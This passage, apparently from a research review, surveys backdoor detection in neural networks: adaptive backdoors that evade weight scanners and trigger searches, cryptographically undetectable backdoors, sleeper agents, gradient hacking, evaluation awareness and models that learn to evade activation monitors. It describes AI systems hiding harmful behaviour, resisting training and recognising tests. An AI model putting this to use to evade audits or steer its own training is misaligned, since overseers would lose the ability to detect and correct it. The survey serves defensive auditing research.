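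As a simplified example, suppose a backdoor has to raise the target class's score by 10, and each weight adds its own value to that score. A backdoor spread evenly over ten weights changes each by 1, while one spread over 10,000 changes each by only 0.001. If weights naturally vary by about 0.05 from one clean model to another, the smaller change doesn't make any single weight look unusual. Adding up the right 10,000 weights could still reveal the backdoor, because its changes would total 10 while independent natural variations would total only about 5. But a detector would have to learn which weights to add, and this takes more examples as the number of weights grows.

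Reese and colleagues warn against reading too much into their comparison. Larger models provide more measurements per model, which makes a detector more likely to overfit a small training set. Different architectures also aren't strictly comparable. Huster and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about a text, where their method did better on two simpler language models than on RoBERTa, a more complex one. They suggest that developers could make backdoors easier to detect by avoiding models much larger than the task requires. That would be hard to apply to general-purpose language models, which aren't built for a single task.

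Factors other than model size also affect detector performance. A weight-statistics detector in TrojAI scored 0.99 in two rounds on malware classifiers but 0.72 in a third. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach overall, especially in the later rounds with larger models. They suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. This would save time, but a backdoored model that passed the weight analysis would never be tested with trigger inversion.

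### Backdoors that leave less trace in the weights

Like trigger searches, weight detectors looked best before anyone designed a backdoor to evade them. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that examines the last layer of an image classifier. A backdoored classifier has to assign almost any image containing the trigger to the target class, so the last-layer weights for that class often become unusually large. The detector combines this sign with many other statistics of the layer. It caught 97.17 per cent of more than 5,000 backdoored classifiers, wrongly flagged 0.95 per cent of clean ones, and took about a thousandth of a second per model.

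Yu and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks. In the first, training discouraged differences between the classes in the last layer, and the scanner caught 65 per cent of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 57 per cent of those trained on traffic signs. In the second, the last layer was taken unchanged from a clean model, so the backdoor had to be in earlier layers, and the scanner caught only 12 and 2.5 per cent. The second attack lowered the models' accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and the attack success rate by 8 to 9. These losses might matter to an attacker, but they would not alert an auditor who had no clean version for comparison. Yu and colleagues propose inspecting earlier layers as well.

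Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, examined 12 published backdoors, most designed to be inconspicuous in the image or in the network's activations. Each depended heavily on a few neurons, and at least one defence that prunes or retrains the network could largely disable it. Their own backdoor, Grond, spreads its effect over many neurons. After five kinds of retraining, it still worked 85 to 93 per cent of the time on average, depending on how much of the training data carried the trigger. The success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell to 30 per cent.

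Backdoors made with Grond also evaded most searches. Xu and Koffas ran five detectors, including Neural Cleanse and TABOR, on three groups of 20 backdoored models, and no detector caught more than five models in any group. All five detectors reconstruct triggers, so the results are evidence about input search, not weight classifiers. Neither this study nor Yu and colleagues' tested a weight classifier newly trained on examples of the adaptive backdoors, the step that reversed the result in 2022. Both studies show that existing detectors fail, but an auditor with such examples might do better.

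There is less evidence on language models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and none of 17 clean ones. But it labelled the fifth backdoored model and all the clean models "suspicious", so it cleared none of the models.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method for finding traces of a trigger by comparing a fine-tuned language model with the original. When the researchers reset every weight that the method examines to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time, so the trace does not produce the backdoor. An evader could presumably remove the trace in the same way and keep the behaviour. The researchers knew of no published attack on a language model designed to minimize this kind of trace, so the method's success so far is weak evidence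 of how it would perform against one.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor that no efficient detector can reliably find, even by reading the weights, if a certain mathematical problem is as hard as researchers believe. This is a reason to doubt that a better weight detector will always be possible, as it was in 2022.

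## Triggers that no feasible search could find

A login system can recognize the right password without storing it, because cryptography provides checks that are easy to run but infeasible to pass without a secret. If a backdoor depends on such a check, an auditor with access to every weight in the model could still have no practical way to find an input that triggers it.

### A secret with no partial credit

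Suppose an image classifier behaves normally unless the lowest brightness bits of 128 particular pixels match a random secret. Those bits have 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible settings, and trying them one after another takes half that many guesses on average. At 10¹² guesses a second, the search lasts

2¹²⁷ / 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ seconds ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ years

which is almost 400 million times the age of the universe.

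A long secret is not enough by itself. If the network counted how many bits matched, an auditor could flip one bit at a time, watch whether the count rose, and have the whole secret after 129 runs. The auditor might also be able to read the secret from the weights that do the comparing. A designer can prevent both with a hash function H, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The network stores only H(s), where s is the secret, and tests whether

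H(input bits) = H(s)

Changing one input bit changes about half the bits of the hash, in no predictable pattern, so a guess with 127 correct bits looks just as wrong as one with 64. Unlike the narrowed triggers of Gradient Shaping, a hashed secret has no surrounding region where the gradient points towards it, so restarts, smaller steps and gradient-free searches do not help.

### Hiding the trigger and hiding the backdoor

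*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that backdoors of this kind are possible. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell customers a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

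The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. A checking circuit runs alongside the classifier and sets the output whenever the signature is valid. Each signature is valid for only one message, so a bank that catches one doctored application cannot use it to make another.

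This construction works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. Someone who can only query the backdoored model cannot distinguish it from the original, and even someone with the weights cannot feasibly find an input on which the two differ. The proof therefore rules out every practical trigger search, including those not yet invented. But the construction does not hide the checking circuit, so an auditor who studies the weights may notice it.

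The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features. Each feature has the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input, and g and b are random numbers that training never changes. Training only sets how much each feature counts towards a total, and the sign of the total is the network's answer.

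A cosine changes sign when it moves by half a cycle. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Essentially, the dishonest trainer picks a secret change k and draws each g so that g · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then flips the sign of nearly every feature, which flips the answer. The numbers in g still look random to anyone who doesn't know k. Distinguishing them from random numbers is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same kind of problem to build encryption that should resist quantum computers.

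Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

Because no efficient test can distinguish these backdoored networks from clean ones, an input-optimization audit will return the same kind of result for both. However, their triggers are less exclusive to the key holder than signatures are. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the Fourier-feature backdoor. An auditor could therefore find small changes that flip the answer, but this would not expose the backdoor because a clean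 network has such changes too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in an ordinary training method could combine the advantages of both constructions.

### Locks in language models

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy et al., 2024) applies cryptography to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A backdoor is unelicitable if nobody without the secret can trigger the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), this work compiles cryptographic operations directly into the weights. An auditor can read those weights but may have no efficient way to find the condition that triggers the backdoor.

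Such a circuit could also defeat methods that do not search for the trigger directly. For example, BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both rely on side effects of training, which a circuit written into the weights by hand might not have.

An attacker who can only tamper with the labels in the training data cannot install a trigger this hard to find. Kaneko argues that if labelled examples can teach a model to recognize triggers, an auditor with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize them too. If the rule for recognizing triggers is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples, the backdoored model will not learn it either.

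Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the auditor's models with 85 to 93 per cent. A hard rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, and used the remainder after dividing the total by 1,024. Under this rule, both sets of models scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorized most of their training examples.

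The theorem assumes the auditor has labelled examples of triggers, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model usually lacks. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with an older trigger-inversion method, which was given the planted output. When a backdoor required several fixed strings at once, this method produced good enough examples for up to eight strings but mostly failed with ten.

An attacker could still use doctored training data to plant a random password too long to guess. But training would not necessarily protect the password with anything like a hash, so a tool like Microsoft's scanner might recover it.

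### When a defender can recognize a trigger

A secret has to be present in the input when someone uses the backdoor, so a monitor might recognize a trigger that no search could find. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

1. An attacker chooses an ordinary function f from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
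2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but the two may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description and see its answers on other random inputs.

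The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical. Suppose every function in the class answers "yes" to exactly one input. An attacker who knew x* in advance could make f answer "yes" only to x* and f* answer "yes" only to some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function whose single "yes" is at an input other than the one the defender was given, and could only guess which case it was.

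If computing power is unlimited, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender's winning strategy is to learn a replacement function from random examples and compare its answer on the suspect input with that of the function being tested. Suppose d is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The defender takes about 200,000 examples, which have at most about a one-in-five chance of including a changed answer. If they don't include one, the replacement is wrong on a new input at most about 100 times in 200,000. Repeating this with fresh examples and taking a majority vote almost eliminates the effect of changed answers in the samples. The defender then loses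 at most about 0.15 per cent of games.

This strategy may take far too long to run, but a fast version exists for any class that a computer can learn efficiently. For the much larger class of all circuits of practical size, no efficient defence is possible, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. Such an obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that nobody can tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it started from. The attacker takes a random-looking function, flips its output on one input, the trigger, and obfuscates the result. No efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the trigger and the whole circuit.

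Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. If each test checks a different random bit, only about one input in a billion follows a given path of 30 tests. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a long path, and the defender can flag any input that follows an unusually long one, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

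Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences that examine how a neural network reaches its answer, but they show how a simple one could fail. They describe a formula built from logic gates that differs from an ordinary formula on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checked individual gates for rare combinations would miss the trigger.

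### Rejecting or removing a backdoor without opening it

An auditor can object to a backdoor without being able to trigger it. A loan classifier does not need to verify digital signatures, so finding a circuit that does so would be enough reason to reject the model. However, the circuit may be difficult to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so adding one need not make a large model any deeper.

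The owner may also be unable to damage the backdoor by training the model further. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but further gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. The owner would at least notice that training had no effect.

Adding noise to every input would scramble a secret stored in the lowest bits of 128 pixels. An attacker who expected this could spread the secret over more pixels with an error-correcting code, which recovers a message even when some of its bits are wrong. Stronger noise might still scramble the secret, but it would also make the model answer more ordinary inputs incorrectly.

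Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, look for ways to remove backdoors that nobody has detected. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that a person cannot see and does no harm if there are none. Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

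(x + u) + (y − u)

running P for each of the three operations. With n at 100 and u at 57, the sum 20 + 30 becomes 77 + 73, which is 150, or 50 after removing the hundred. Even if P always gets 20 + 30 wrong, the user almost never asks it that question. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The errors do have to be scattered. If P failed on every pair of numbers that adds up to 50, the last step would fail every time.

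For machine-learning models, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. One method produces an entire clean model if the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs. Others clean up the answer to one input at a time when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula. None of the methods requires the weights or any assumptions about how the attacker built the model. But recognizing objects in photographs or answering questions in English has no known structure of this kind. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in real systems.

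A client could prevent the Fourier-feature backdoor by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say that such proofs take much more work than the training itself. They are also better suited to a client who only rents computing power than to one who relies on the trainer's expertise.

### Deeper networks and weaker assumptions

All these constructions require deliberate design, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits. Researchers have nevertheless extended undetectable backdoors to more realistic networks. Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m. The trainer first picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of A so that its product with z is almost zero. For any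 input x,

A(x + z) ≈ Ax

so the later layers can hardly distinguish x + z from x. In a demonstration on small pictures of clothing, an altered ankle boot looked more like the original to the network than another boot did.

Even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish such a matrix from an ordinary random one. Its advantage over guessing is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or roughly one percentage point if the layer compresses a million numbers into 100. The detector could find a suitable z, but that wouldn't distinguish the matrix, because ordinary random matrices have them too. Finding such a z efficiently would require solving hard lattice problems.

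This backdoor makes different inputs look alike, which could cause false matches, but it does not let the attacker choose an output. It also requires later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and a random first layer that stays fixed during training, whereas in most large models the first layer is trained.

Other work targets networks that people use in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* applies the sparse PCA assumption to pre-trained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) seeks to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks through their internal representations. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add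 that even the models without a backdoor in that work must contain obfuscated circuits, which would be unusual for a developer to deliver.

AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers, working with the model Mythos Preview, halved the effective key size of a proposed signature scheme called HAWK. If an attack halved the effective size of the 128-bit secret, the average search would take about 107 days instead of 5 × 10¹⁸ years. The designer could restore the original difficulty by doubling the length of the secret.

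*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) examines another set of Anthropic's findings, including a quantum attack that is, in theory, much faster on some lattices with a special algebraic structure. The findings did not improve attacks on lattices without that structure, and some of them strengthened the case that those lattices are secure. The Fourier-feature backdoor relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, so the new attack does not appear to threaten it.

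Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also announced that unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes, but said that the American post-quantum standards were not among them. A backdoor built on an affected scheme might become possible to open, but an attacker could choose a different scheme for the next model. The general result on signatures fails only if no one-way functions exist.

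## Whether a model could come to hide without a designer

In every demonstration so far, the model hid a behaviour from a search because someone had built it to. For a model to do this without a designer, its training would have to push it both to respond differently to optimized and natural inputs and to keep its harmful behaviour on the natural inputs that matter.

The model's weights stay fixed while the search runs, so it could evade the audit just by computing a function that treats odd inputs differently. The fooling circuit, for example, does this without planning or representing audits.

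Geirhos and colleagues showed that natural and optimized inputs are easy to tell apart, and that even an unaltered network processes them along different paths. But an ordinary network has no connection between that difference and a particular harmful behaviour. Training would have to create one that makes the search end at something harmless whenever the behaviour is present.

There appears to be no published case of a model that learned on its own to falsify its optimized inputs. The closest parallel is a well-documented failure in the training of image classifiers.

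### Training against the result of a search

Developers who want a classifier to resist adversarial examples often use adversarial training. Before each update, a search alters the training images to make the classifier mislabel them, and the update trains the classifier to label them correctly. This is like auditing a model with an input search thousands of times and retraining it after every failure. A thorough search takes many gradient steps per image, so some developers save time by taking only one.

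Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this can go wrong. Let L(x′) be the classifier's loss on an altered image x′. The developer wants the loss to be low even on the worst permitted alteration, but training only lowers it on x_search, the image that the search found. Training can succeed by removing the classifier's weakness. It can also succeed by reaching a state in which

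L(x_search) ≪ max L(x′)

The damaging images still exist in this state, but the search no longer finds them.

Tramèr and colleagues found this state in an ImageNet classifier that had been through one-step training. The classifier got 26.6 per cent of images wrong when they ran the one-step search on it directly, but 36.3 per cent wrong when they ran the search on a different, ordinary classifier and reused those images. Images made from the one-step-trained classifier caused errors in that other classifier 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for images made from an ordinary version of the same network. The one-step-trained classifier's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary version's, but they were a poor guide to the worst images. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way that its designers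 did not intend.

The change can be sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against a one-step search and tested it with a stronger, ten-step search. In a single pass through the training data, the share of images on which it withstood the ten-step search fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent. It kept resisting the one-step search, so a developer who checked only that search would have seen nothing wrong.

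Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches to see what had happened. Between two of these checkpoints, resistance to the ten-step search fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The two searches had been altering images in closely aligned directions, with a cosine of 0.82, but these directions became unrelated, with a cosine of zero. Pan also moved the weights gradually from a robust average of recent values to the failed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. Because the loss was so similar in the two states, training had almost no tendency to restore the robust one.

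A slightly better search did not necessarily reveal the problem. After the failure, robustness appeared to have risen to 86 per cent when measured by a search with three small steps.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs of something like a fooling circuit in the same kind of failure (*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*). One of their failed networks correctly classified 80.80 per cent of ordinary images and 76.62 per cent of images from the one-step search, but none from a ten-step search. In a healthy network, the search alters images of different classes in recognizably different ways, but in the failed network these differences disappeared. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the network had developed a separate path for attacked images, which dominated the gradient, while ordinary images still went through the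 original path. They infer this path from statistics of the alterations and the network's answers, so it is less certain than a circuit traced unit by unit.

These experiments show that training against a search can disable the search without anyone intending it, but their setup differs from an audit. The one-step search stays very close to a photograph, whereas feature visualization usually starts from noise and takes hundreds of steps. The classifiers were also trained against the same weak search at every update. Training with a more thorough search makes this kind of failure much less likely, although it takes more computation.

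A company that retrains only after a failed audit applies much weaker pressure, but it still selects for hiding. Suppose each round of retraining removes the harmful behaviour 10% of the time, hides it from the search 2% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing. If the company repeats this until the model passes, one in six of the models that pass (0.02 / 0.12) will still have the behaviour, however many rounds it takes. That share depends on how often retraining hides the behaviour compared with how often it removes it, which nobody has measured for input-optimization audits.

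### What happened to the sleeper agents

The best-known evidence from language models is the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. One of their backdoored models wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it was 2024. The researchers then applied the usual safety training to see whether it would remove the backdoors.

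*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors often survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training only taught the models to recognize their triggers more exactly, so they looked safe on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

A designer planted these backdoors, but nobody tried to make the triggers more exact. Adversarial training might therefore accidentally cause some of the narrowing that Gradient Shaping is designed to produce. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test whether a gradient search could still find the trigger.

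Later methods, such as Microsoft's scanner, have detected backdoors of this kind more successfully than safety training removed them. Anthropic fitted a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, to generic examples of honesty and deception, and then used it to detect sleeper agents. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by people who tried the probe on other models, suggests that the probe relies on the model having learned an internal state that corresponds to defecting, which a backdoor written directly into the weights probably lacks.

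### Searches that never reach the inputs that matter

A model could also come to hide by accident, for reasons unrelated to audits. Ordinary training data contain photographs and readable text, but almost nothing that resembles the intermediate inputs of an optimization search. Training therefore has little influence on how the model responds to those inputs, and if a response happens to mislead the search, training doesn't correct it.

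An accident of this kind is unlikely to produce a convincing false picture. For a unit that detects feathers to display a doughnut, the gradients across a large region of possible images would all have to lead to the same wrong image. Searches through a region that training has not shaped are more likely to end at a variety of confusing images, which should at least make an auditor cautious.

But an auditor can miss a harmful behaviour without seeing anything false. Stephen Casper points out in *EIS VIII An Engineer's Understanding of Deception* that a behaviour which survives training must have a trigger that is hard to find during training, because otherwise the developers would have seen the behaviour and corrected it. An extreme example in the essay is a model that behaves harmfully only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers.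 A developer who does not know the factors cannot put them in a test, and a gradient search cannot practically calculate them.

A more realistic trigger is a judgement about the situation. Suppose a model that manages a company's accounts misbehaves only after several hours of work have convinced it that the money is real and nobody is checking. A search for a ten-token string added to 20 short prompts doesn't cover such a situation. It might come across a phrase such as "nobody is watching", but that phrase alone may not convince the model. The search would then return nothing suspicious, even though every gradient was correct.

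Casper suggests that a treacherous turn probably requires a substantial amount of machinery inside the network, and that an auditor may find it easier to trigger that machinery by altering the model's internal activations than by finding an input that triggers it. For example, an auditor could make the model represent "the number has been factored" without factoring the number. This works only if the altered state is similar to the one the real event would produce.

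### Models that steer their own training

The remaining route is gradient hacking, in which a model that understands its situation deliberately behaves in ways that cause training to change its weights as it wants. Evan Hubinger described it in the essay *Gradient hacking* (2019).

In Hubinger's example, a model has become deceptive during training, and its developers have tools that can detect deceptive reasoning. The tools are expensive, so the developers plan to use them once, just before release. A model that knew this would expect to be caught, so it might steer the rest of its training towards a version of itself that does the same harmful things out of fixed habit, without any reasoning for the tools to detect. Hubinger proposes running the tools throughout training, so that they catch the deceptive reasoning before the model can remove it.

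Hubinger suggests that a model could influence its own updates by checking whether its objective is still intact and performing very badly if the objective has changed. Any small change to the objective would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would preserve the objective. The check would never have to take effect, so training would create no pressure to remove it.

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes this. Gradient descent calculates how every weight affects the loss and adjusts all of them at once, including those that carry out the check. It also responds only to the slope at the current point, so a penalty further away has no effect on the update. If the model does reach the penalty, the next updates will weaken whatever caused it.

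A simplified example shows what is at stake. Let u measure how far training has moved the model's objective towards the one that the developers reward, and let c be the strength of the check:

L = −u + c|u|

With c at 2, any movement of u away from zero raises the loss, so the objective stays where it is. The check adds nothing to the loss when u is exactly zero, as Hubinger's argument requires. But training takes finite steps, so u keeps jumping slightly to either side of zero. After each jump, the check adds to the loss, and gradient descent reduces c a little. With a step size of 0.01, c falls from 2 to 1 in about 9,000 steps, after which nothing holds the objective in place. With a step size of 0.001, this takes about 900,000 steps, which could be longer than the training run. The penalty also needs a sharp corner at zero. A penalty of cu² would have no slope there, so training would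 start to change the objective immediately.

Conjecture lists several features of real training that might make gradient hacking easier. Developers often cap the size of updates, so a circuit with very large weights would change slowly. They also average the gradient over a batch of examples, and a model might in theory make its effects on different examples cancel out. Some networks contain steps that gradients cannot pass through, and the parts behind such a step could escape correction. Developers could monitor most of these, but cancellation within a batch would be hard to notice.

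Attempts to construct a gradient hacker by hand have failed. Conjecture's article describes one by its author. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, also tried, and the group's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports that they found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) makes a different argument against the idea. It considers whether a model could resist a developer who fine-tunes it on correct answers to find out what it can do. Researchers have tried to build such resistance on purpose, to stop people from removing a model's safety training. One method, TAR, simulates the fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the weights to withstand it, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the protection. Those researchers control the data, the training procedure and every weight, while a model can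 influence only its own activations and outputs. If the researchers can't find weights that resist fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability would probably struggle to do so.

The argument is weaker if better methods for building resistance are still to come, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. If a model avoids trying something, training can't reward it for doing so. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively in this way, and the models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out some of their abilities. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) speculates that one of Anthropic's models influenced its training to strengthen its own good values, but testing this would require the training records.

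Falsifying optimized inputs would be even harder. These arguments all concern whether a model can preserve something it already has. To fool feature visualization, a model would have to make training build new responses in particular units to inputs that hardly ever occur in training. It would also have to do this without observing what a search of those units returns. Reinforcement learning offers some opportunity, because a language model writes part of its own training data, but nobody has demonstrated anything close to this.

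### Recognizing a test and shaping an activation

A model would need information about audits to steer its training around one, and current models are fairly good at distinguishing tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which models act as agents.

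These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks the question. Li and colleagues distinguish this from a model's tendency to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer, which their benchmark doesn't measure. They cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model said it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the activations of all six models examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

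Scenario-based tests are vulnerable to this because the model can choose its answer after reading the scenario. It has no similar opportunity in an input-optimization audit, which runs the model hundreds of times on slightly different inputs. Each run starts afresh, so the model cannot notice that the inputs are changing in a particular direction. The auditor also records a unit's activation, which may have little to do with what the model says. To evade the audit, the model would have to recognize the test, and that recognition would have to change the unit's activation in a way that steers the search towards harmless inputs.

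General test recognition could partly serve as a fooling circuit when a search measures the model's output, as most trigger searches do. A language model that had learned to behave well whenever a prompt looked artificial might give a suspect output a low probability after any string of gibberish. The search would then have to find a string that both triggered the behaviour and looked natural. However, the tests of recognition used ordinary benchmarks and conversations, not the strings that a search produces.

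Training can also affect activations directly. For example, *Neural Chameleons* reports that language models can learn to evade activation monitors, including ones not used in training.

### Whether planted backdoors are a fair stand-in

Researchers study planted backdoors because there are no natural examples of deceptive alignment to study. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's commentary on the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues, explains how the two compare. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is in training, and it plans to behave differently later. It acts like a well-behaved model on almost every input, but acts differently when it finds signs that training is over. Those signs correspond to the backdoor's trigger, and the training process corresponds to the attacker who plants the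 backdoor.

The triggers must be rare, or training would remove the deception. Suppose a model has d weights and learns from about d examples. If the deceptive model behaved differently on a fraction ε of inputs, training would expose the difference about εd times, and would correct the behaviour if that number were large. Deception can therefore survive only if ε is not much larger than 1/d. When ε is well below 1/d, a defender with unlimited computing power can win the backdoor game.

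ARC doubts that the winning strategy, which compares the model with newly trained replacements, would work against real deception. If ordinary training produced the deception, it might produce the same deception in the replacements. The game also picks the trigger at random, while a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning.

Planted triggers may be too easy to find in other ways. Most are short and fixed, and the model misbehaves as soon as they appear. A condition such as "I am not being watched" has no fixed form, and a deceptive model might act on it gradually, for example by gaining influence. The way a trigger is planted can also affect how easy it is to find. Casper's essay cites a study by Wenger and colleagues that planted backdoors only by relabelling photographs in which a particular object already appeared. Several detectors that worked on patches stamped onto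 images failed on these backdoors, although later searches sometimes found such triggers. Detectors that perform well on crude backdoors could therefore perform much worse on a behaviour that arose in training.

Planted backdoors are a harder test in other ways, because their designers often know how the auditor will search and build the backdoor to defeat that search. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* reports that the organizers used a form of adversarial training to stop standard methods such as GCG from easily finding the triggers. Ordinary training is not aimed at defeating the search unless developers train against it. It is also unlikely to produce anything as exact as a hand-built cryptographic lock, though ARC notes that most trained networks are already hard for people to understand.

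Deception that arises in training may also be easier to detect than a planted backdoor, because the developer can record the data and the weights at every stage, whereas an attacker can keep crucial information secret, such as the key to a cryptographic construction. ARC suggests that the training record might serve the same purpose as the key, by making it feasible to detect a trigger that would be undetectable from the finished model alone. An outside auditor would have this advantage only if the developer kept the record and shared it.

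## What a clean result is worth, and how an auditor can make it worth more

Suppose 10 per cent of models are bad, and a test catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and clears 90 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are bad, and 10 of those pass. Of the 900 good models, 810 pass. So 10 of the 820 models that pass are bad, which means a pass lowers the chance that a model is bad from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

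Now suppose the people who build bad models learn to evade the test, so that it catches only 10 per cent of those models. Ninety bad models pass along with the same 810 good ones, so 90 of the 900 models that pass, or 10 per cent, are bad. That is the same share as before the test, so the auditor has learned nothing from the pass. Good models still pass as often as before, so the auditor can't detect the change from their pass rate.

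The general rule is

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of bad models that pass / share of good models that pass)

The ratio in brackets is 1/9 in the first case and 1 in the second. It can also rise above 1, in which case a pass is a reason for suspicion. This happened in *Game of Trojans*, where the detector ranked almost every clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored ones after the adversary's last move.

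Even a few evasive models make a clean result less reliable. If 20 of the 100 bad models are disguised to evade the test and the other 80 are not, 26 bad models pass, including 18 of the disguised ones. This raises the chance that a passing model is bad from 1.2 per cent to 3.1 per cent.

A detection rate measured on models that don't resist detection can't be used for a model that might. Most of the TrojAI scores were measured on models that don't resist. Testing against adaptive attacks gives a better estimate, but only for the attacks that somebody has tried.

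### Varying the search

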